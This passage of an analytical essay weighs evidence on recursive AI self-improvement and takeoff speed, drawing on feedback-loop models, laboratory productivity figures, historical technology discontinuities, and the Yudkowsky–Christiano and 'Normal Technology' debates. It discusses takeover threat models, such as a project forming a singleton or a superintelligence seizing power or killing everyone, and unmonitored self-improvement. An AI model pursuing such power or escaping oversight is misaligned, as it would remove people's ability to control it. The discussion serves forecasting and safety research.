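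The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate collected, each point would have to raise research effort by about 42 per cent. If it rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate, about 7 per cent is enough, and the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds that. A different estimate of past progress could therefore reverse the conclusion without any new evidence about how much AI helps researchers.

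A second estimate, based on material in their paper, points the other way. Older data on how models trade quality against quantity imply that one more index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on research as a whole is that gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running those copies. Even with a gain of 30 per cent, the share would have to be half for the overall effect to reach 15 per cent. Companies don't publish that share. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but if that part started very small, it could still be well short of half.

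Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They found none of the proposed bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom each patient infects. For a single developer, it is

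R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the feedback gain, or how much a small improvement in AI capability would raise later research productivity if none of the gain were lost. χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review, training and deployment. σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects die out if R is below 1.

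Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of that gain survives, and the next step becomes 4 per cent harder. R is then 0.75. If a company reviews AI-written code more efficiently and 80 per cent of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2, although the AI system is no better. χ can be high at a company with many human reviewers if they work quickly, and low at a fully automated laboratory if most of its results are wrong, so it doesn't measure autonomy.

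The formula for R does not include the number of researchers or chips. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the baseline pace of research brings improvements twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so R stays the same. His simulations show why speed is a poor guide to whether a feedback loop is running away. He set one level of capability to represent human-level AI and a higher one to represent superintelligence, and varied only the parameter a. The highest values of R below follow from his formula.

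| Scenario | a | Highest R | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 years | 96 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 years | 74 years |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 13 years | 25 years |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8 years | 11 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 years | 5 years |

The years are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so Burtsev chose most of the other settings to produce a range of outcomes.

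A developer with no feedback but ten times the baseline research pace would reach human-level AI in 2.4 years, sooner than the developer in the last row. Fast progress is therefore not sufficient evidence of a runaway loop, and slow progress does not rule one out, because a loop just above the threshold starts slowly. If R is 1.1, a development cycle takes six months and progress gets harder at 20 per cent a year, a small lead takes about 38 years to double. Even with unlimited researchers, the lead could not double faster than about every 3.6 years unless the cycle became shorter.

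AI progress probably sped up in 2024 without a runaway loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April of that year. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. At Anthropic, at least, Claude was still writing only a few per cent of the code ten months later, so the cause was probably a better method found by people, not AI-written code.

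R eventually falls below 1 in all of Burtsev's scenarios because he assumes a fixed limit to what the current research approach can achieve. A new approach could raise the limit and start another round. He also models several developers who learn from one another, which can push the group's R above 1 even when each developer's R is below 1.

### What the laboratories report

The most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

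The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Self-assessment is a weak measure here because they had to imagine working without tools that some of them had used daily for a year.

Anthropic's tests of Claude are easier to interpret. In one, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a very large gain on a real part of AI research, but it is the part that suits AI best, because the result can be scored by timing the program.

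Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. The best Claude model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when its researchers had chosen badly, the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it also depends on Claude as the judge.

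In a longer project, Claude agents tried to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In Burtsev's terms, a is large here, but χ is doubtful.

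Anthropic's most recent headline figure is the share of research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

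People can easily mistake a share of the work for a speedup. If that 26 per cent had taken 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. The real gain could be smaller, because some of Claude's work is work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors unfixed without Claude.

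*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Anthropic's 26 per cent mostly concerns capability. Anthropic expects a bottleneck at the review stage once Claude writes code faster than the company's engineers can read it.

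OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI had set itself the goal of having such an intern the previous autumn, and the claim to have met it is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's figures for agent workdays measure how much work it hands over to agents, but not how many researchers the agents could replace.

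### How much faster research is as a whole

Anthropic does not claim that AI has doubled its pace of progress, which it estimated would require a gain in staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. If the observed gain is fourfold, the estimate implies that people would have to work 40 times as fast to double overall progress. Redwood guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and that a true fourfold gain would therefore be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

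Anthropic and Redwood disagree mainly about the elasticity of progress to labour. If that elasticity is constant, Anthropic's estimate implies a value of about 0.19, at which a fourfold gain in labour makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Redwood's guess implies about 0.43, at which the same gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Redwood also doubts that the gain is fourfold. If it were twofold, progress would speed up by about 14 per cent with the lower elasticity and 35 per cent with the higher one, and either speedup would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the pace of research.

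Some academics also doubt the laboratories' claims. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The laboratories' incentives are a good reason to seek outside evidence, though they don't show that any particular number is wrong. Several of Anthropic's own caveats also give reason to doubt its headline figures.

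### Tests of open-ended research

AI systems have carried at least one small research project from start to finish. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call it an early proof of concept and note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

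One accepted paper can't establish a success rate. In the laboratories' own tests, AI systems do best when someone has already set the goal and the scoring method. Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern in companies' system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

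The trend is also in dispute. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own chart, which Help Net Security reproduced, shows every category of research activity rising since the start of 2026. Both could be true, because a company can run many more agents without the agents getting better at research. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how many useful improvements result, and neither measure counts those.

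### The 22-author paper

A paper by Chan and colleagues drew attention in September 2026 partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of progress within months or less.

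Their central calculation begins after full automation. It uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With the average estimate of r, each further doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

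The result is very sensitive to r. When r is 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues use, the same model gives no acceleration. The 90 per cent intervals around the three estimates are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, where progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting everyone who had published a paper in the area, which could bias r in either direction. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave out bottlenecks in computing power and data. In their model, an infinite series of doublings would take less than 19 months, so progress becomes infinite soon after the tenfold point. They acknowledge that this cannot happen and that nobody has tested such models at anything like these growth rates.

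They support the idea of a huge automated workforce with another rough calculation. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that every copy would have useful work to do, which was the issue in the argument over the copies of Ava.

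Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They rely on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so this is the same comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent, not a new measurement. They also suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This extrapolates METR's time horizons far beyond 16 hours, where METR already considers its measurements unreliable.

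Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but argue that governments should prepare anyway because the stakes are high. They want governments to consider making AI companies report what share of their research and development budgets goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. These figures would replace some of the weakest assumptions in the calibration, and the companies presumably already record them.

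## Whether progress would come as a sudden jump

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop could build up in steps small enough for people to follow. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on how AI might transform society, treats the speed of progress and its continuity as separate factors. Progress can be fast and still continuous, just as a car that reaches 100 kilometres an hour in three seconds passes through every lower speed.

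A smooth takeoff could also be quick. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson draws on a model with no built-in jumps to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. Assuming this happens by 2100, he puts the chance that it takes less than three years at about 50 per cent, and less than three months at about 10 per cent.

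Whether progress is smooth or sudden matters mainly because it affects how much warning people get. If progress is fast but smooth, weaker systems will probably cause smaller problems first, though perhaps only months earlier. A sudden jump could mean that no system alarms anyone before the first dangerous one.

### AI Impacts' survey of past technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to estimate how likely one is in AI. It measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance arrives. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 units delivers 100 years of progress in 5, a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls anything over 100 years large. Because some historical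 trends are too patchy to extrapolate, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. To find them, the group collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for abrupt-looking graphs, and then looked for data. In these trends, 63 events caused discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but only ten events caused large, robust ones.

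| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of a military payload | 351 |
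| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | first intercontinental missile | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | a copper-oxide ceramic | warmest superconductor | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and the average trend had one about every thousand years. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, the project's lead researcher wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

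An invention can be famous without causing a jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The two AI trends in the survey were also fairly smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that was an important advance in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was very short.

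### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

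Several jumps came from crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not make the crossing until their range reached some 1,600 miles, and by then they had been getting faster for 16 years. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone watching the separate trends in speed and range could have predicted the jump, as Grace suggests for missiles, which followed a similar pattern.

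Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

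The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher extrapolates. If ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not explode, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola. Someone extrapolating that curve could see an economic explosion as a continuation of the trend, not a discontinuity.

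### Yudkowsky and Hanson on where power comes from

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI progress could come as a sudden jump, and his best-known evidence is the human brain. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he writes that this "lightly suggests" general intelligence has a critical threshold, just as a machine can become far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He considers recursive self-improvement the most important reason to expect a sharp break, but not the only one.

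The economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008 about whether AI progress would come as a sudden jump. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each would help others invent the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. On this view, powerful AI would depend on many small innovations spread across many groups. No single project could pull far ahead of the world, because it would keep needing the others' discoveries.

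Hanson's picture fits how developers have built AI so far, but it describes innovation by people who learn from one another. Yudkowsky's example shows that a modest biological change can have enormous effects. It doesn't show how likely AI developers are to find a comparable change, or whether they would find it all at once.

### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more specific argument for smooth progress. Before anyone can build a very powerful AI system, someone can probably build a slightly worse one. If the better system could transform the world, the worse one would be worth a lot of money, so developers would already have built and sold it. Christiano therefore expected AI to have large effects on the economy before superintelligence arrives.

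Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. A trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when something else changes, but AI developers work directly on usefulness. AI Impacts' results give this some support. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two discontinuities in total, neither large. Nuclear weapons fit his argument less well, because governments cared a great deal about explosive power and it still jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate.

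Christiano also proposed calling takeoff "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now grows at about 3 per cent and doubles in about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by historical standards. AI Impacts lists his definition alongside Bostrom's, which reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

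A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* helps to show that the test measures speed more than continuity. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100 per cent of human output. That rise nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth supplied the rest, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

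If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output begins its first one-year doubling when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. With human output growing at 3 per cent a year, the total rises by only about a quarter in the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast. Yet AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Replying to Christiano in a written exchange in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system usually comes first, but denied that its effects must be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per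 cent of its transactions.

He thought Christiano's answer about chimpanzees missed the point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small addition to an ape's brain turned out to work for metallurgy and spaceflight too. Small changes with such broad effects therefore exist, and AI developers might find one before weaker systems have had time to change the economy.

Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure, because regulation and slow-moving institutions could keep a capable system out of use for years. An AI system that could design a vaccine in an hour would change little if approval still took months. He expected the economy to stay close to its old trend until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone. A failure of Christiano's test could reflect slow adoption of AI rather than a jump in what AI can do.

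His argument about self-improvement uses the reactor again. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations, and if the figure is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in design therefore turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. But neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, whereas AI systems improving one another at a rate just above the threshold would start slowly, as in Burtsev's model. Crossing the threshold would produce a sudden jump only if the systems improved one another in very short cycles or by much more than the minimum each time.

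A further objection, published in Astral Codex Ten, is that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards. AlphaGo astonished the Go world when it beat leading professionals, but DeepMind's internal ratings of the program might have risen steadily. Those ratings wouldn't have helped anyone outside the company anticipate the wins. The objection is fair, but people who look for a jump can likewise choose whichever measure moved most abruptly, so both sides would have to name their measure in advance.

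Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance that the one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it. He put the chance of a world as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky described at 10 to 20 per cent.

### AI progress since 2023

Measures that combine many tests have risen fairly smoothly. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to about 15. Since then, the top score has passed between companies every few weeks, as Hanson's view would suggest, and no company has pulled far ahead.

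Scores began rising faster in 2024, but they did not jump to a new level in a single step. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the old pace would have been about 80 points, nearly twice the entire rise since GPT-4. Even a jump equal to one year of progress at the new pace would be 15 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored just one point more than its predecessor.

AI Impacts' ten-year standard is too demanding for a field that moves this quickly. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 50% reliability, doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Suppose a new model raised it overnight from 16 hours to two working years. That 256-fold increase, or eight doublings, would equal only about three years of progress at the previous rate, so AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity. The lack of ten-year jumps in recent AI is therefore weak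 evidence that the next few years will be manageable.

Scores on single tests have risen far more abruptly. On the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, the best score on comparable terms rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in early September.

A smooth improvement in ability can produce a steep rise like this. Suppose each task on a test takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the task.

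| Steps done correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 97.6 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 61 per cent |

In this invented example, which does not reproduce the foundation's scoring, reliability per step rises by only nine percentage points, but the test score goes from almost nothing to more than half. Test designers add to the effect because they tend to publish a new test when models can hardly do it at all, so its scores start near zero and the steep rise is still to come. An index that combines many tests looks smoother because scores on the individual tests rise steeply at different times.

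The shape of the test probably doesn't explain the whole jump, however. In this simple model, going from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent requires mistakes to become about 11 times rarer, or to halve three and a half times. METR's trend implies one halving every five months, so this would take about 17 months, but it took less than six. On these assumptions, progress on ARC-AGI-3 was roughly a year ahead of the general trend. Developers may have worked hard on this kind of puzzle once the test was public, or models may have improved unusually quickly at learning unfamiliar tasks. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

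Some critics overstate how smooth progress has been. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI performance has followed smooth mathematical laws since 2012, with no sign of acceleration. But El Louadi calculated his main curve by using an established formula to estimate how much models should have improved as computing power grew, which guarantees a smooth line whatever their measured performance. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as models approach that maximum. Progress on Epoch's index, which has no maximum score, did speed up.

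### Why the record cannot settle what follows full automation

Since 2023, AI's general capability has grown in steps that were small compared with a year's progress, even when the pace nearly doubled. This is good evidence for Christiano's view of how AI develops while people do much of the research. It is much weaker evidence for his economic prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. World output is not on course to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by 2029 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if test scores had risen smoothly.

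Nobody has data from a period in which AI systems did all the research. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) expected little agreement about what would follow human-level AI, because nothing similar had happened before. The past trend is also a poor guide because the need for human work may have kept it steady. If AI does 90 per cent of a project instantly and people do the rest, research is ten times as fast, as in the hundred-day project. At 99 per cent it is a hundred times as fast, and at 100 per cent people no longer limit it. AI's share could therefore rise smoothly while the speed of research shot up near the end. How far the speed rose would depend on any remaining shortages of computing power and experiments.

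AI systems already write code much faster than people do, but they can't yet carry most long research projects through without help. If they become able to complete whole projects, the speed of research could jump even if neither their speed nor the length of the work they can handle had improved unusually fast. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was a similar case, because aircraft were already faster than ships but had lacked the range to cross the ocean. Laboratories could watch for such a jump by tracking how much of each project still waits for a person, which would be more informative than another test score.

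## From greater capability to power, and which catastrophic risks need an explosion

Bostrom's catastrophe requires rapid growth in machine intelligence to lead to power. He expected a fast takeoff to put one project so far ahead that it could form a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the highest decisions. Someone can accept the rapid growth and still reject the step from intelligence to power.

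### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for rejecting it is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. They argue that people should expect AI to affect society as other powerful general-purpose technologies have, and should stop thinking of it as a separate species.

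*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate them with software. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what the product is good for and start making simple apps. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to a world where everyone has software made just for them.

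Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster research raises only some of them. Suppose the stages take one, two, five and twelve years. If AI made the first stage, invention, instantaneous, the whole process would take 19 years instead of 20. The last stage is the least predictable because it often depends on new laws or on many organisations changing together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

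Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and institutions, and AI is one more tool. An AI system should therefore be compared with trained people who also use AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, says that on this view people will keep control and more and more jobs will consist of directing AI systems.

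They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think that much of the remaining error in both tasks is unavoidable and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't refute the prediction outright, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, but it suggests that professional persuaders were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

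### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as the essay, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The AI Futures Project team behind it replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that most of the essay's speed limits no longer matter.

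The AI Futures Project's best argument is that the most aggressive adopters of AI set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, where a bad prediction can ruin a life. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases once it reached real hospitals. The AI Futures Project says its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces instead. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, so their customers could take ten years to adapt without slowing the research.

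This answers the essay's point about adoption for the early part of an intelligence explosion, which could take place inside one company, but it works less well for what comes afterwards. A superintelligence in a data centre would still need factories, laboratories or people willing to follow its instructions. The AI Futures Project suggests that it could influence officials to remove the obstacles, but that assumes intelligence can be converted into power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

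Another dispute is over why self-driving cars took so long to develop. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the problem is that AI systems learn too little from each example. That is a fair point about learning, but even if a car learned to drive in an afternoon, its developers would still have to prove to regulators and insurers that it was safe, and measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a lot of driving.

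The AI Futures Project is also unpersuaded by the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017), a partly joking paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. It's unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Similarly, a system might be so far ahead of people that the choice of definition of intelligence wouldn't matter. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the essay's main claim, because we can know that one thing is much more intelligent than another without knowing which of them controls, for example, the electricity supply.

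A commentary, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, adds that profit and the race between the United States and China will weaken the barriers to adoption. Many of these barriers are rules that people made and could drop. A government that feared losing a war might let an AI system control weapons long before a hospital let one choose treatments.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In their guide, published five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

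The guide also says that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. The phrase "and should be" makes the thesis partly a recommendation. If governments gave AI systems free access to banks and weapons, the forecast would be wrong, but the recommendation would seem even stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

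The teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* have since found some agreement. Their joint statement of November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, calls for measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, which implies that neither team thinks such a loop is harmless. The *AI 2027* team also wrote that they expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research.

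Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the main claim. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and one from August on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In October, Narayanan defended the framework again in an interview that The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

### Adoption and finished products

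The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that rate of half a point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. This is fast for a business technology, but far too slow if AI were about to transform the economy within months.

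The survey is limited because it counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts the same as a bank that automates a thousand jobs. Surveys of doctors show how much the wording matters. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Use can also lag far behind access. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

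Software provides better evidence of a gap between AI's capabilities and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

These figures fit the earlier example of the hundred-day project. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. If coding had taken about 36 per cent of the work, releases would rise by 30 per cent, and even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, because much of the extra code may have been unnecessary. We can also infer little from it about work inside an AI company, where code can be useful without customers or a public release.

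### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply across the whole economy. His answer depends on substitution, which also decided whether AI labour could make up for scarce chips. If cheap computing can replace workers and other inputs, the economy will shift towards its fastest-growing part and growth will speed up. Otherwise, the slow parts will hold back the rest.

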